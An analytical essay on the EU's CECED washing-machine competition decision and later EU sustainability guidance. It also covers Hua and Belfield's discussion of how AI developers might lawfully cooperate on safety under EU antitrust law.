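# The EU's CECED washing-machine decision as a precedent for AI safety cooperation

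## The washing-machine agreement and the law it had to satisfy

In the CECED decision (2000/475/EC) of January 2000, the European Commission ruled on an agreement among nearly all the companies making washing machines for the European market. The companies had agreed to stop making and importing their least energy-efficient models. The Commission, which enforces EU competition law, found that the agreement restricted competition but exempted it from the law's prohibition because it would save electricity and reduce pollution. The case is named after CECED, the European association of household-appliance manufacturers, which had submitted the agreement for approval.

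The decision was long a subject for specialists in competition and environmental law. People now also cite it in discussions of AI governance to suggest that competing AI developers could lawfully agree on safety limits. How well it supports that claim depends on which parts of the agreement the Commission objected to and on the procedure, since abolished, under which it gave its approval.

### The prohibition and its exception

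Article 101(1) of the EU treaty, numbered 81(1) in 2000, prohibits agreements between companies, decisions of trade associations and "concerted practices" that may affect trade between member states and have the object or effect of restricting competition. In a concerted practice, companies knowingly coordinate their conduct without having settled any terms. If an agreement breaches Article 101(1) and no exception applies, it is void and the Commission can fine each participant up to 10% of its annual turnover.

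The words "object or effect" give an authority two ways to establish a breach. Usually it must show how the agreement affects prices, output, quality or choice, compared with the market as it would have been without the agreement. It doesn't have to show this for agreements that are by nature very harmful to competition, such as price-fixing, which lawyers call restrictions by object. Authorities judge an agreement's object from its terms, aims and economic setting. A respectable purpose is no defence at this stage, as the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2008 in a case about Irish beef processors who had agreed to reduce their industry's excess capacity. The treaty's own examples of forbidden agreements include those that limit or control production or technical development, which is close to what the washing-machine makers did.

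To qualify for the exception in Article 101(3), an agreement must meet four conditions. It must improve production or distribution, or promote technical or economic progress. Consumers must receive a fair share of the benefit. The companies may accept only restrictions that are indispensable to achieving these aims, and they must not gain the power to eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products concerned. Even a restriction by object can in principle pass this test, and the CECED agreement did.

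### Notification then, self-assessment now

Until 2004 only the Commission could apply the exception. Under Regulation 17, a 1962 procedural law, companies notified the Commission of their agreement and asked for either a "negative clearance", a statement that the prohibition did not apply, or an exemption. CECED asked for one or the other on 22 October 1997, according to the official Spanish text of the decision, the European Commission's *Decisión de la Comisión de 24 de enero de 1999* (2000). Notification was slow, and CECED waited 27 months for an answer. But it protected the companies from fines for what they did under the agreement while they waited, and it could end in a formal decision that set out exactly what they were allowed to do and until when.

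Regulation 1/2003 abolished the system from 1 May 2004, so companies can no longer obtain an exemption decision like the one CECED received in 2000. Companies now judge for themselves whether Article 101(3) covers them, and national authorities and courts can apply the exception as well as the Commission. Under the regulation, whoever alleges a breach of Article 101(1) must prove it, and a company that relies on Article 101(3) must prove that its agreement meets the four conditions. If the restriction is one by object, the accuser's burden is fairly light, so most of the burden falls on the companies. Companies that misjudge find out afterwards, from a fine or a lawsuit for damages. The Commission can still write an informal guidance letter on a novel question, but the letter does not exempt anyone or bind a court.

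### What the manufacturers agreed

In *Are Voluntary Agreements an Effective Energy Policy Instrument?*, Rezessy, Bertoldi and Persson write that European appliance makers strongly opposed regulation when the EU was preparing minimum efficiency standards for refrigerators and freezers. The makers offered negotiated targets instead, which would leave them freer to decide how and when to drop inefficient models. By this account, the Commission was willing to accept such agreements in place of legislation if they included quantified targets, fairly independent monitoring and some form of sanction, and if the participants accounted for at least 80% of EU sales. The last requirement is in tension with competition law, because an efficiency agreement is a poor substitute for legislation unless almost every company joins, but the more companies join, the less competition remains outside it.

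The European Commission found that the original parties to the CECED agreement held about 90% of the market. The largest were Electrolux (17.9% in 1996), Bosch-Siemens (11.5%) and Whirlpool (10%). Companies that joined later, including Arçelik of Turkey and Iar Siltal of Italy, raised the total to 95%. Between 77% and 96% of households already owned a machine, depending on the country, so most sales were replacements. The number of machines sold was flat, their total value was falling, and factories ran at no more than about 75% of capacity. Imports from outside the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein) made up only 5 to 7% of sales.

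The agreement used the efficiency classes from the EU energy label. A 1995 directive required this label on washing machines, which it sorted into seven classes, from A for the most efficient to G for the least, by the electricity they used per kilogram of laundry. In the text of 24 September 1997, which CECED (2004) reprinted in full, the participants promised to stop producing machines in classes E, F and G for the Community market, and importing them into it, after 31 December 1997. They made exceptions for class E machines that held 3 kg or less, and for machines with a vertical axis. They promised to do the same for class D after 31 December 1999, except for machines that held 3 kg or less and those that spun at under 600 revolutions per minute.

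Besides this ban, the agreement set a fleet target. The participants would help lower the average energy consumption of all the machines they produced for Europe, weighted by volume, to 0.24 kilowatt-hours per kilogram by the end of 2000. They also made softer promises about clearer operating manuals, washing at lower temperatures and connections for hot water.

An independent "notary", the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers, collected each company's figures and released only the consolidated results. CECED undertook to keep a database of every model the participants sold and to send the Commission a yearly report, which the public could get for free. The agreement provided for no fines. A participant that went on making or importing a banned machine would get a written warning and a month to modify or withdraw it. If the participant did neither, CECED would strike it off the list of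 signatories and issue a press release. Any manufacturer, importer or retailer with its own brand could join, and CECED said it would approach the main non-European makers.

### Why the ban restricted competition and the target did not

The European Commission found that only the agreement's ban on the lower energy classes, D to G, fell within the prohibition in Article 101(1). Before the agreement, each company could make and import machines of any class, and as a group they made and imported all of them. They competed partly on energy use, since buyers could compare it on the label and manufacturers advertised it. By agreeing to give up classes D to G, the companies jointly decided a product characteristic that each had previously decided for itself. The Commission therefore classed the ban as a restriction by object.

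The Commission reasoned that the agreement would affect manufacturers differently. Some already concentrated on classes A to C. They gained certainty that no other participant would offer less efficient machines, which were generally also cheaper, and this certainty was valuable in a stagnant market with strong rivals. Other large manufacturers had more than a third of their machines in the classes to be withdrawn. They would have to spend money on upgrading, which would raise their costs and bring their prices closer to those of their competitors. The Commission counted this as a distortion of price competition. Buyers would also lose part of the existing range. The Commission accepted, however, that the agreement did not directly cut output, since better machines would replace the ones withdrawn.

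Several of these points concern effects, which the Commission did not strictly have to show to find a restriction by object. One of them also appears to be wrong, though the finding does not depend on it. The Commission wrote that electricity producers would have to limit their total output by 2% as demand from washing machines fell. But all washing machines together used only roughly 2% of the Community's electricity, and the expected saving was about a fifth of that, so the reduction would have been nearer 0.4%.

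The fleet target served the same environmental purpose as the ban. It obliged the companies to contribute, as far as possible, to an industry-wide average, but did not specify what each had to deliver, so each manufacturer could still choose its own mix of products. The European Commission concluded that the target had neither the object nor the effect of restricting competition. It also accepted the exchange of data. Competition authorities are usually wary of such exchanges because rivals who can see one another's sales can more easily coordinate. Here, however, the data went through the notary, competitors received only aggregate figures for the previous year, and the companies needed some such system to measure their progress. The Commission also had no objection to the promises to inform consumers and spread energy-saving technology.

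A restriction must also be appreciable before the prohibition applies, and the Commission measured the scale of this one in two ways. The agreement would remove 1,718 of the 2,730 models on the market in 1995, or just under 63%. But classes D to G made up only 10 to 11% of the machines sold in the Community in 1997, though even that was almost as much as the Austrian, Swedish and Benelux markets combined. Either figure alone gives a misleading impression of the agreement's scale. Part of the gap must come from models that sold in small numbers. Part may also come from the two-year difference between the counts, because some companies had already begun to withdraw the machines concerned by 1997.

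### What the exemption covered, and when

CECED's members declared in 1994 that they were willing to run an efficiency programme, and they had a proposal by the beginning of 1996. According to the agreement, as reprinted by CECED, manufacturers had since then "been feeling obliged to act in its spirit". The European Commission found evidence that several of them had cut or ended production of the affected classes before the agreement took effect. It held that this conduct was itself an agreement, or at least a concerted practice. Competitors can therefore come within Article 101(1) while they are still negotiating, if they begin to act as though they had signed.

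Under Regulation 17, the exemption could not start before the date of notification, so it ran from 22 October 1997 to 31 December 2001, when the agreement itself expired. It did not cover the coordination of 1996 and most of 1997, but the Commission imposed no penalty for that period.

The decision evidently dates from 24 January 2000, although the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its legal acts, gives the year as 1999, apparently because someone wrote the old year by mistake. The English and Spanish titles of the European Commission's *2000/475/EC* (2000) both have the 1999 date. That date cannot be right, because the preamble cites a regulation that the Official Journal published in June 1999, and the text refers throughout to Article 81, which was Article 85 until the Treaty of Amsterdam renumbered it in May 1999. CECED gives the date as 24 January 2000, and the press reported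 the exemption as news the following month, for example in Agence Europe's *Commission authorises agreement between European producers and importers of washing machines* (2000), dated 11 February.

Both deadlines in the ban, the end of 1997 and the end of 1999, had passed before the Commission ruled. The companies therefore carried out the core of their agreement relying only on having notified the Commission of it.

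### Results, later agreements and the turn to regulation

CECED lists four reports to the Commission on the agreement, issued between August 2000 and November 2003. It puts the average consumption of machines produced in 2001 at 0.208 kilowatt-hours per kilogram, comfortably better than the target of 0.24. But the target may have been easy. The Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) published averages for machines sold, rather than produced, of 0.249 in 1996, 0.242 in 1997 and 0.234 in 1998. On that measure, the market was within 1% of the target in 1997, the year of signing, and beat it in 1998, two years early. Rezessy and colleagues treat the agreement as one of Europe's successes, but they also say a major risk of such deals is that their targets amount to little more than business as usual. It is hard to say how much of the improvement is due to the agreement, because manufacturers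 had been acting on it since 1996, when member states were also putting the energy label into force.

Twelve manufacturers signed a second commitment in October 2002. It eliminated nearly all the remaining class D machines by the end of 2003 and set a new fleet target of 0.20 for 2008. The average in JRC's series was already below that target by 2004.

Meanwhile the Commission had dealt with several similar agreements, not all in the same way. Agence Europe's *Voluntary agreement between European manufacturers of electric motors to reduce sales* (2000) covers a deal in which about twenty companies with 80% of EU sales undertook to halve their sales of low-efficiency motors by 2003. The Commission saw no restriction of competition in that deal. The reason may be that a promise to sell fewer of a product leaves each company more room than a promise to sell none. That would fit the distinction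 between the fleet target and the ban in the washing-machine case.

CECED's agreements of November 1999 on dishwashers and electric water heaters contained bans. Agence Europe's *Commission approves agreements to reduce energy consumption* (2001) describes both agreements as restricting competition. The European Commission (2001) closed its examination of them in November 2001 because it found that the energy savings and environmental benefits outweighed the restrictions. CECED notes that the water-heater case ended with a comfort letter, an informal letter in which the Commission told companies that it saw no need to act but did not grant a formal exemption. Of CECED's three bans, only the one on washing machines received a full decision setting out the Commission's reasoning, so later writers on the subject have had to rely on that decision.

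In March 2007, CECED announced in a press release that top executives were discontinuing the voluntary efficiency agreements for large appliances. The second washing-machine commitment expired in December 2008, and JRC reports that the manufacturers did not renew it and called for legally binding requirements instead. JRC does not explain why companies that had fought regulation in the 1990s now wanted it. Free riding is a plausible cause. Rezessy and colleagues had warned in 2005 that usually only manufacturers based in the EU join such agreements, which leaves importers free to sell the models that members have given up. The threat of being expelled from a list of members does not affect a company that never signed. Legislation covers importers too. Michel writes that a regulation banned all washing machines below class A from December 2011 and all those below A+ from December 2013, regardless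 of who made them.

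## How the Commission justified the exemption

Once the Commission had found that the ban on classes D to G restricted competition, it could exempt the agreement only if the agreement met all four conditions of Article 101(3). The Commission assessed these in recitals 47 to 67, the numbered paragraphs that set out its reasons. Most of the argument is conventional, but under the second condition the Commission made a claim about pollution that it has since narrowed.

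### Four years instead of eight

The first condition requires technical or economic progress. The European Commission reasoned that a machine that gives the same wash for less electricity is technically better and causes less pollution at the power station. It expected new machines under the agreement to use at least 15 to 20% less electricity than 1994 models. Manufacturers had cut average consumption by 40% between 1978 and 1994 without any agreement, but the Commission calculated that a 20% improvement would take eight years at that pace and four years under the agreement.

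CECED estimated the total saving at 7.5 terawatt-hours (billion kilowatt-hours) a year by 2015, if machines in classes A to C replaced the withdrawn models one for one. Washing machines in the Community used 38 terawatt-hours in 1995.

The agreement can't have been responsible for all of that saving. The saving amounts to a fifth of the electricity washing machines used, yet classes D to G made up only 10 to 11% of sales in 1997. For their removal to save that much, those machines would have had to use more than three times as much electricity as the rest, which is implausible. CECED must have compared the new machines with older, less efficient ones already in people's homes. Owners would have replaced most of those by 2015 anyway, since a machine lasted 12 years on average. The 1997 sales figures are an imperfect baseline, because some manufacturers had already begun to act on the agreement.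 But going by the Commission's own comparison with the past, the agreement provided a head start of about four years.

The Commission considered whether cheaper washing might lead people to wash more often, which could in principle use up everything the better machines save. It thought this unlikely, but gave no figures. It also hoped that the agreement would steer research towards machines better than class A. That hope can't have been an important reason for the exemption, because elsewhere in the decision the Commission wrote that technical limits made such improvements unlikely in the medium term.

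### What buyers paid and saved

The second condition is that consumers receive a fair share of the benefit. Bringing a machine from the lower classes up to class C would add 6.30 to 60 euros to its production cost, or 1.2 to 11.5% of the average selling price. The Commission found that buyers would recover the extra expense through lower electricity bills in 9 to 40 months, depending mainly on how often they washed and what they paid for electricity. Even a buyer who needed 40 months would have more than eight years of savings left on a machine with an average lifespan.

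The cheapest machines would probably cost more, but the price of class A and B models might fall, because manufacturers who could no longer compete across the whole range of energy classes might compete harder on other things, including price. The Commission expected any such gains to reach consumers because manufacturers competed strongly with each other and retailers had bargaining power.

The price increases would be uneven, however. According to the companies' figures, if the average machine sold used 0.23 kilowatt-hours per kilogram, prices would rise by 1 to 2% in northern Europe but by 8 to 14% in southern Europe and the United Kingdom, where less efficient machines sold better. The Commission mentioned this when it described the market, but when it applied the second condition, it didn't consider whether buyers in those countries would gain overall. It also didn't discuss households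 that would struggle to pay the higher price, even if they would save money later.

### The price of pollution

The other benefit was cleaner air. CECED estimated how much the agreement would reduce power-station emissions by 2010, and the European Commission gave a range of prices per tonne of each pollutant. Multiplying the two gives between 230 and 363 million euros, apparently per year, though the Commission did not publish this result.

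| Pollutant | Reduction by 2010 | Price per tonne | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide | 3.5 million tonnes | €41–61 | €144–214 million |
| Sulphur dioxide | 17,000 tonnes | €4,000–7,000 | €68–119 million |
| Nitrogen emissions | 6,000 tonnes | €3,000–5,000 | €18–30 million |
| Total | | | €230–363 million |

The carbon dioxide price needs some caution because the Commission described it in two ways that can give very different figures. It called the price an external cost, which normally means the harm that pollution does to other people, but described it as the marginal cost of reducing emissions, which is the cost of avoiding one more tonne. The Commission also conceded that cutting these emissions at the power station would be more effective than cutting them through washing machines.

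The Commission concluded that the benefits to society would be more than seven times the added purchase cost, on assumptions that it called reasonable but did not list. If that ratio compares one year's avoided pollution with one year's purchases, the added cost can't have exceeded about 33 million euros on the low estimate of the benefits, or 52 million on the high one. That would pay for upgrading some 550,000 to 860,000 machines a year at 60 euros each, or 5 to 8 million at 6.30 euros each. So the ratio depends heavily on how many machines needed upgrading and what the typical upgrade cost, and the Commission published neither figure. It also didn't state which years it had counted or whether it had discounted later benefits. If CECED derived the emissions from its figure of 7.5 terawatt-hours, the benefits include savings that would have come without the agreement.

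In the contentious last sentence of recital 56, the Commission added that these environmental results would give consumers a fair share of the benefits even if the buyers of washing machines gained nothing individually. Competition authorities normally take "consumers" in the second condition to mean customers for the product concerned, since those customers bear the restriction. Here the Commission accepted a gain to the public at large in place of a gain to those customers.

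The exemption did not depend on that step. The buyers did gain, so the Commission did not have to decide the case that the sentence describes. When it summed up in recital 57, it relied on the buyers' return on the extra expense as well as on the agreement's wider costs and benefits. Manuel Martínez López, a Commission official, put the point more cautiously in a summary of the decision in the Competition Policy Newsletter (2000), writing that if buyers had not received their savings, "the net contribution to society's economic welfare would still be positive". An agreement could make a positive net contribution to welfare without giving consumers the fair share that the treaty requires.

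The evidence for the two kinds of benefit also differs in quality. The estimate of the total environmental benefit depends on how many machines the agreement affected and how quickly the market would have improved without it. The payback period depends on neither, because it is calculated for a single machine.

### Why weaker measures would not do

On the third condition, indispensability, the European Commission noted that the ban left manufacturers free to choose how to reach class C and did not affect any other feature of their machines. It then considered whether a less restrictive measure would have worked as well.

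The most serious alternative was to drop the ban and set a stricter fleet target. In theory, this could have reduced pollution further and left each company more freedom, because a manufacturer could have offset its class D machines by selling more in classes A and B. The Commission objected that powerful buyers, such as big retail chains, might concentrate their orders on the cheap lower classes and keep manufacturers from meeting the target. A manufacturer could respond by choosing on its own to stop making those machines, but the Commission thought this would in practice amount to applying the minimum standard. An agreement that included the retailers might solve the problem, but it would take more negotiation and monitoring and might restrict competition even more.

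Part of this is unconvincing. A company that drops a product on its own doesn't breach Article 101, so unilateral withdrawal is legally different from a joint ban, even if shops end up selling the same machines. A better answer is that no company would want to refuse an order its rivals were ready to fill. The Commission also didn't discuss setting a target for each company. Such targets would have bound the participants more tightly than an industry average while still letting them choose their own mix of products.

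The Commission dealt more briefly with two other alternatives, information campaigns and the Community eco-label. Information campaigns would not be enough, because the energy label already told buyers what they needed to know, and buyers still didn't take into account the pollution their choice imposed on others. The eco-label was a voluntary award for the least harmful products, open to machines in classes A and B, and did nothing to remove the worst machines. The Commission regarded both measures as complements to the ban.

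The Commission did not examine legislation as an alternative, although the Community could have imposed the same minimum standard by law. Martínez López, in the Competition Policy Newsletter, saw it as an advantage of the agreement that legislation was unnecessary once a minimum standard existed in practice.

### What competition remained

The fourth condition was that competition must survive. The agreement covered 95% of the market, but the European Commission gave more weight to what the companies still competed on than to how many of them had signed. The main distributors agreed that price, brand image and technical features could matter more to buyers than energy use. All manufacturers had access to the technology for classes A to C and could choose among many ways of applying it. About 90% of sales were already in classes that the ban did not affect.

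The Commission added that companies outside the agreement remained free to make and import machines in the lower classes, so the agreement created no appreciable barrier to entry. This is true, but outsiders held only about 5% of the market, so it can't have been much of a safeguard. It also conflicts with the environmental case, because every cheap class E machine an outsider sold would have reduced the saving. The argument from price and brand is much stronger, because the companies had agreed on one characteristic of their product and continued to compete on the rest.

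### Narrower guidance from 2004

The Commission later narrowed the claim in recital 56 as it turned its approach into general guidance. Its first Horizontal Guidelines on agreements between competitors, adopted in 2000 and published in 2001, had a chapter on environmental agreements (Bellis, 2023). The next version, published in 2011, did not.

In 2004, as the notification system ended, the European Commission issued guidelines on the exception. They do not bind national courts or authorities, but they set out how the Commission interprets the four conditions. Companies must normally show benefits in the same market as the restriction. Under paragraph 43, benefits in a separate but related market can count if substantially the same consumers receive the benefits and bear the restriction. This leaves little room for the case described in recital 56, where society benefits but individual buyers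 do not.

In the 2011 guidelines, the European Commission (2011) discussed a hypothetical agreement that closely resembles CECED's. Washing-machine producers with 90% of the market agree to stop making models that fail certain environmental criteria, and more expensive machines replace them. The Commission again concluded that the agreement would probably qualify for the exception, but on different grounds. It counted the extra washing programmes on the newer machines and the buyers' savings on water, electricity and soap. Those savings arise outside the market for washing machines, but they go to the people who buy the machines, so they pass the 2004 test. The Commission assigned no value to cleaner air for anyone else, although counting that benefit had been the most unusual part of its reasoning in the CECED decision.

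### The Dutch coal plants

In a Dutch case from 2013, buyers would have had no savings to offset a higher price. Four energy companies planned to close five coal-fired power stations from the 1980s before the end of their economic life, as part of a national Energy Agreement between public and private organisations. *Green Agreement in the Electricity Market* (Noviello and Tey, 2021) gives the closing dates as 2016 and 2017. The industry's trade association asked the Netherlands Authority for Consumers and Markets (ACM) whether the plan was compatible with Dutch and EU competition law.

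ACM concluded that the plan would on balance harm consumers and offered too few environmental benefits. According to the Dutch price-comparison site Pricewise (2013), ACM expected the closures to raise electricity prices by removing about 10% of generating capacity. ACM also doubted the climate benefit because the EU's emissions trading system caps the total carbon dioxide that power stations and large factories may emit. When a plant closes, another company can use its allowances, so total emissions stay the same unless governments also lower the cap.

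Households that bought washing machines paid more but received a better product, whereas Dutch electricity customers would have paid more for the same electricity. The coal plan therefore comes close to the situation the Commission imagined in recital 56. ACM weighed the plan's environmental benefits and found them too small, rather than ruling them out in principle, so the case is weak evidence against the reasoning in recital 56. But it shows how much that reasoning depends on the figures.

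ACM's decision drew heavy criticism, much of it for undervaluing the benefits. A board member replied, in ACM's *Private arrangement in Energy Agreement to withdraw production capacity from the market*, that the authority had not done a full social cost-benefit analysis and had taken no view on whether the closures were socially desirable. ACM's view was also provisional. According to Lexgo's *Dutch competition authority concludes that elements in the Dutch energy agreement violate*, ACM suggested that a similar arrangement might be acceptable if it did less harm to competition.

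### Collective benefits in the 2023 guidelines

In the chapter on sustainability agreements in its 2023 Horizontal Guidelines, the European Commission accepts collective benefits, which are gains to society at large, such as cleaner air, that arise whether or not the individual buyer values them. To rely on these benefits, companies must describe them, provide evidence for them and define who receives them. They must also show that the consumers in the market substantially overlap with the beneficiaries or form part of them. Only the share of the benefits that goes to those consumers counts, and that share, together with their individual benefits if necessary, must outweigh the harm to them.

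Two of the Commission's examples show how the overlap requirement works. Drivers who buy cleaner fuel also breathe the cleaner air, so companies that make an agreement on fuel can count that benefit. But if clothing companies agree to use cotton that needs less water and fertiliser, the environmental benefit arises where the cotton grows, and few of their customers live there. The companies could count it only to the extent that their customers were willing to pay more for such cotton.

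This version again uses washing machines as its example. All the producers agree to phase out the three worst of eight energy classes, which make up about 35% of sales. Buyers of those classes will pay at least 40 to 70 euros more, but the average buyer recovers this in one to two years, and the overwhelming majority within four. The producers first tried advertising campaigns, which failed because buyers found it hard to weigh future bills against a higher price today. The Commission considers that such an agreement would probably qualify for exemption. This time it also counts the environmental benefits, because washing-machine buyers make up most of the population, but only for pollution that other measures, such as emissions trading, do not already address.

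On these terms the CECED sum would shrink, though it might still be large enough. Carbon dioxide, which makes up about 60% of it, would drop out because emissions trading now covers power stations. The reductions in sulphur dioxide and nitrogen emissions would leave 86 to 149 million euros, still more than two and a half times the highest purchase cost compatible with the Commission's sevenfold ratio. Most European households owned a washing machine, so most of the people who breathed the cleaner air would at some point also have paid for a better machine. This calculation has all the gaps of the original figures, but it suggests that an agreement like CECED's could meet the overlap requirement fairly easily.

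The European Commission is now more explicit about how legislation affects indispensability. If the law already obliges each company to do something, an agreement to do it together is not indispensable. Companies may still agree on a substantially higher standard than the law sets or, if the law leaves room, on reaching the legal goal faster or more cheaply. The Commission also recognises that a company may hold back from investing in a sustainable product because rivals could copy it without sharing the cost. Article 101 still applies to agreements that public authorities encourage, but companies are not liable if the authorities compelled them to conclude the agreement.

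The fourth condition is now fairly easy to meet. An agreement may cover a whole industry as long as the companies still compete vigorously on at least one important feature, such as price. They may eliminate competition for a limited period if this doesn't affect how competition develops afterwards. The Commission's example is a temporary limit on one variant of a product while the companies introduce a sustainable substitute.

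Colangelo (2024) reads the chapter as cautiously confirming the Commission's traditional position while making some room for broader benefits. Bellis welcomes its return but finds the guidance inadequate, and notes that the Commission remains suspicious of agreements that may raise prices. The Commission admits that it has little experience of measuring collective benefits and intends to say more once it has dealt with cases. In the meantime, it invites companies to ask for informal guidance. But the law firm Stibbe points out in *Solace for companies seeking guidance on sustainability agreements* that the Commission, unlike ACM, does not promise not to fine companies whose plans it has informally approved.

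## What Hua and Belfield argue about AI cooperation

In *AI & Antitrust* (2021), Hua and Belfield asked how companies developing AI could cooperate on safety without breaking EU competition law. The article doesn't mention CECED or washing machines, although people associate it with the argument that CECED would allow AI developers to agree on safety limits. Hua and Belfield are also more doubtful about exemptions than that argument suggests.

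### Fourteen forms of cooperation

Hua, a competition lawyer, and Belfield, a policy researcher, both held posts at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge. They worried that companies racing to build very powerful AI would neglect safety, and they assumed that some cooperation between those companies was desirable. They examined fourteen forms of cooperation that researchers had already proposed, many of them in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), a report Belfield co-wrote with Brundage, Avin, Wang and others. The proposals ranged from sharing reports of accidents to giving away extraordinary profits.

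For each proposal, Hua and Belfield first looked for a way to keep the arrangement outside Article 101(1), such as having a company act alone or letting an independent body handle sensitive information. They turned to Article 101(3) only if that failed. This order makes sense now that companies have to prove for themselves that they meet the four conditions of Article 101(3).

American companies also have to consider EU competition law, because it covers agreements made abroad that affect trade in the EU. Hua and Belfield also thought the Commission would probably find out about an agreement. A company that had fallen behind could complain about the leaders, perhaps with evidence from discussions it had attended.

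### OpenAI's Assist Clause

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI made a pledge known as the Assist Clause. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

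A pledge by one company alone is not an agreement, so it falls outside Article 101(1). But Hua and Belfield warned that this could change if other companies published similar pledges. In a 2016 case about container shipping, the Commission took the preliminary view that carriers could breach the prohibition by publicly announcing future price increases, even without direct contact. Hua and Belfield therefore advised OpenAI not to persuade its competitors to adopt the clause. The advice is legally prudent, but one company's pledge does little to stop a race among several.

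Carrying out the pledge is riskier because helping the leader normally takes an agreement, although a company that slows its own research without consulting the leader still acts alone. Felstead (2025) made a similar point under US law in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, noting that OpenAI promised to settle the details in "case-by-case agreements", so the other company would presumably have to consent.

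Some joint research agreements qualify for a block exemption, which automatically exempts a category of agreements. Hua and Belfield doubted that it would cover this one. If the new AI improved on existing technology, the exemption would apply only if the companies' combined market share did not exceed 25%, and the leader might well already have a strong position in that market. The block exemption also excludes agreements that limit output.

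That leaves an individual exemption under Article 101(3). The benefit would be a safer, more thoroughly tested AI system, but the companies would have to show that it resulted from their agreement. They might be able to show this if they combined different kinds of expertise. It would be much harder to show that AI would be safer simply because fewer companies were racing to build it. Competition law generally treats such a race as ordinary competition, which is supposed to make products better and safer, so the companies would need evidence that this race does the opposite.

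Hua and Belfield suggested that companies could rely instead on conventional benefits, such as lower research costs, which are easier to measure. But the savings would have to be large to make up for the loss of a serious competitor, and the clause was not meant to save money.

The other conditions raise further problems. If more monitoring or auditing would make AI equally safe, the companies could not show that they needed to combine their research. They would also have to show that users of the resulting AI gained overall. Preventing a catastrophic accident could also benefit people who had never used the system. But Hua and Belfield wrote before the 2023 guidelines and followed those of 2004, under which benefits to such people would not normally count.

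Hua and Belfield described the requirement that competition survive as a "catch-22". An agreement is more likely to be lawful if more companies remain in the race, but it then does less to slow the race. Their answer was to dampen the race considerably while leaving some viable competitors. They thought this might happen anyway, because some companies would probably not comply. This is not very reassuring, since a company that refuses to slow down for safety may be the one the others are worried about.

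The washing-machine makers largely avoided this problem because they still competed on most features of their machines, whereas a company carrying out the Assist Clause would entirely stop competing with the leader to build AGI.

Hua and Belfield also advised companies to cooperate early, because assistance reduces competition more if the assisting company is already close to building the technology itself. But under OpenAI's typical trigger, cooperation would start only when the leader was likely to succeed within two years.

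### Warning competitors before a release

In a 2019 report on its language model GPT-2, OpenAI wrote that it had largely been unable to find out how far other groups had got in replicating it. This made it harder to decide what to publish. One proposed remedy is for a company to give competitors a "heads-up" before publishing research or releasing a product, so that they can point out dangers it has missed.

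Hua and Belfield considered this riskier than most exchanges of safety information. Competitors would learn about one another's future research and could adjust their own plans, or they might agree to delay a release. Either could amount to a restriction by object. The exchange could be unlawful even if the companies disagreed and none of them delayed a release.

To obtain an exemption, the companies could argue that warnings keep dangerous research away from criminals and terrorists. Hua and Belfield advised against arguing that warnings build trust between companies, because they thought that claim was too speculative. Even the security argument would need good evidence. In a 2007 decision on Mastercard's fees, the Commission demanded a detailed analysis based on empirical data and rejected general appeals to economic theory. Companies would find it hard to produce such data on attacks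 that a warning may have prevented.

It is also difficult to show that warning competitors is indispensable, because there is a less restrictive alternative. A company could send its plans to an independent body for review against criteria fixed in advance. Hua and Belfield suggested the Partnership on AI (PAI), a non-profit organisation whose members include technology companies, campaign groups and academic institutions.

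### Agreeing to withhold research

The Partnership on AI was already coordinating discussions on how to publish potentially dangerous research responsibly. Hua and Belfield saw little difficulty with voluntary guidance or a pool of experts whom researchers could consult. They also didn't object to an academic journal setting its own publication policy, since that isn't an agreement between competitors.

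Hua and Belfield were much more worried about norms that would require companies to withhold some research or products altogether. Such norms could be an agreement to limit output, which would make them a restriction by object. The companies could argue that withholding dangerous research improves security, which counts as a benefit in principle. But they would have to explain why they could not publish a redacted version or share the work only with authorised people.

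The companies would also have to show that the gain in security outweighed the loss of competition. Hua and Belfield contrasted this with standards for fire alarm battery life or car emissions, whose benefits are easier to test and measure. They also saw a danger of abuse, because the line between dangerous and harmless research is unclear and leading companies could draw it in a way that held back a rival or a newcomer.

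One of the stricter norms Hua and Belfield include would require a company to get formal approval from a body such as PAI before publishing. Using independent reviewers instead of warning competitors, as they advise, can keep companies from seeing one another's secrets. But if the companies have all agreed to follow the reviewer's decisions, they may still have agreed to restrict output.

Felstead discusses a similar problem in Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), a proposal for developers to pause work when a model shows dangerous capabilities. In one version, each developer separately agrees with the same auditor to pause certain work if any developer's model fails the auditor's tests. Felstead thinks the auditor's independence could help the developers defend this arrangement under US law, but one developer's failed test would still halt another developer's work.

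### Audits, standards and incident reports

Hua and Belfield preferred independent audits to a system in which AI companies inspect one another, which would be riskier because competitors would see each other's confidential research. But the auditor must be genuinely independent. In 2008 an EU court upheld a decision against AC-Treuhand, a Swiss consultancy that had helped chemical companies run a cartel, even though it did not sell the product. If passing an audit gives a company a significant commercial advantage, every developer should also have access to the auditor.

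A safety audit is usually meant to find out what a particular company is doing, so combined figures like those CECED's notary released would be of little use. Hua and Belfield suggested that an auditor could publish how well each company complied without revealing its commercial secrets.

Hua and Belfield also rated open, voluntary standards, such as shared tests of how well AI systems protect privacy, as fairly safe. A standard likely to give its backers market power can still fall outside Article 101(1) if companies remain free to use other standards, competitors can take part in a transparent process, and access to the result is on fair terms. PAI's standards were voluntary and freely available, but Hua and Belfield thought PAI should explain more clearly how it reached its decisions.

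Hua and Belfield argue that public reports of safety incidents should pose no competition risk, because everyone receives the same information. Reports that circulate only among companies could reveal how a competitor's technology works. Removing recent details would reduce the risk but also make the reports less useful for preventing another accident.

The Windfall Clause is a more surprising low-risk case. It is a promise by an AI company to give away part of its profits above a very high threshold, such as a trillion dollars. If companies agreed with each other to make this promise, the agreement could discourage them from growing past the threshold. But Hua and Belfield did not expect it to count as a restriction by object, so the Commission would have to prove its effect on competition, which would involve speculating about how companies would behave. With the Assist Clause, the companies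 themselves would have to prove something speculative, that racing makes AI less safe. The legal risk can therefore depend as much on who has to produce the evidence as on how strong the evidence is.

### The precedents they cite

Hua and Belfield cite the Commission's 1994 decision on a joint venture between two glassmakers, Asahi and Saint-Gobain, to show that safety can count as a benefit. The Commission found that the venture met the conditions for exemption. The venture's new car glass would improve drivers' safety and, because it was lighter, save fuel. Cooperation would also cut research costs and bring the glass to market sooner.

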